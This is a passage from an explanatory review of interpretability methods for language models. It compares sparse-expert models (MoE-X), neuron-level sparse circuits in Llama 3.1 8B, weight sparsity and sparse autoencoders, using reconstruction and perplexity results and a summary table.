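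Sparse activity within the experts mainly improved reconstruction. Replacing GeLU with ReLU cut the number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 and raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, but coverage fell slightly. Adding the new router raised reconstruction to 0.840. In the dense model, however, ReLU lowered both reconstruction and coverage.

Yang and colleagues also trained models on web text. On a separate test set, MoE-X had lower perplexity than GPT-2 at both sizes they tried, but it used about 50% more parameters per token.

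| Model | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 22.83 | 17.19 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 18.36 | 15.43 |
| MoE-X | 19.42 | 14.78 |

An ordinary mixture-of-experts model is the fairer comparison for MoE-X. MoE-X performs slightly worse than it at the small size and slightly better at the medium size, so the changes made for interpretability seem to do little harm to performance. In an automated detection test on 1,000 units, the small MoE-X about matched a sparse autoencoder fitted to GPT-2 Small, and the medium one did better, though its larger size may have helped.

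An expert may be hard to interpret even if its neurons are readable. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) presents evidence that an expert handles a collection of separate, narrow features, rather than one broad subject as researchers have often assumed. Its explanations of routing in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, were about 65% more accurate than explanations based on token statistics. If this is right, experts have much the same problem as polysemantic neurons, and knowing which expert the router selected gives only limited information about the token.

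### Sparse circuits in ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues studied the existing neurons of an unmodified model, Llama 3.1 8B. For the subject-verb agreement test mentioned earlier, they looked for the neurons that make the model prefer "The parents are" to "The parents is". They scored each neuron by the change in its activation when the subject switches between singular and plural, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for the correct verb. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed the others at their average activations.

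Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than sparse autoencoder features partly because they used the output of the MLP layer, which has no privileged basis, instead of the neurons inside it. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of calculating the gradients removed most of the remaining gap. It uses a single backward pass that treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant, whereas the standard method averages gradients from several passes.

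With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy. Each autoencoder had eight times as many features as its input had dimensions, so a larger dictionary might have done better.

Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat-tuned version of Llama finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An automatic search found 257 important neurons, and the researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the activations of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group produced capitals of other states. But the Dallas group includes a neuron whose description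 is mainly about Houston, so a useful neuron may not exactly match its role in the circuit.

The neurons in a small circuit may not be monosemantic outside the task, and the connections between them may be hard to follow. When Arora and colleagues limited the connections as well as the neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep just over 80% of the model's preference. The string-closing circuit in the weight-sparse model has nine connections. The models and tasks are too different to compare directly, but the contrast shows why counting only neurons can make a circuit seem simpler than it is.

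### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What must be trained | Performance or compute | Are the readable parts the ones the model uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A separate network | No loss if used only for reading | Only approximately |
| Sparse weights | A new model | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Yes |
| Sparse experts | A new model, or a converted dense one | Close to an ordinary mixture | Yes |
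| Ordinary neurons | Nothing | No loss | Yes |

Ordinary neurons are the sensible place to start when tracing one behavior in an existing model, because they require no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error. The result from Arora and colleagues therefore weakens the case for changing the architecture just to obtain small sets of important neurons. Changing it may still be justified to obtain neurons with one meaning, or connections that a person can follow.

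Weight sparsity has the strongest evidence of producing connections a person can follow, but only in small models. Sparse experts are the most practical way to build in sparse activity because they keep the compute for a wide layer manageable, though the best evidence about their neurons comes from work on chess. For listing the features of a trained model, sparse autoencoders still give clearer units than neurons do, at least in the one-layer transformer.

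The reconstruction error limits how far researchers can rely on those units. When Yang and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 22.83 to 31.60, an increase of about 0.33 nats in cross-entropy loss. Only reading the features doesn't affect the model's performance, but the features still omit some of the information the model uses to predict text.
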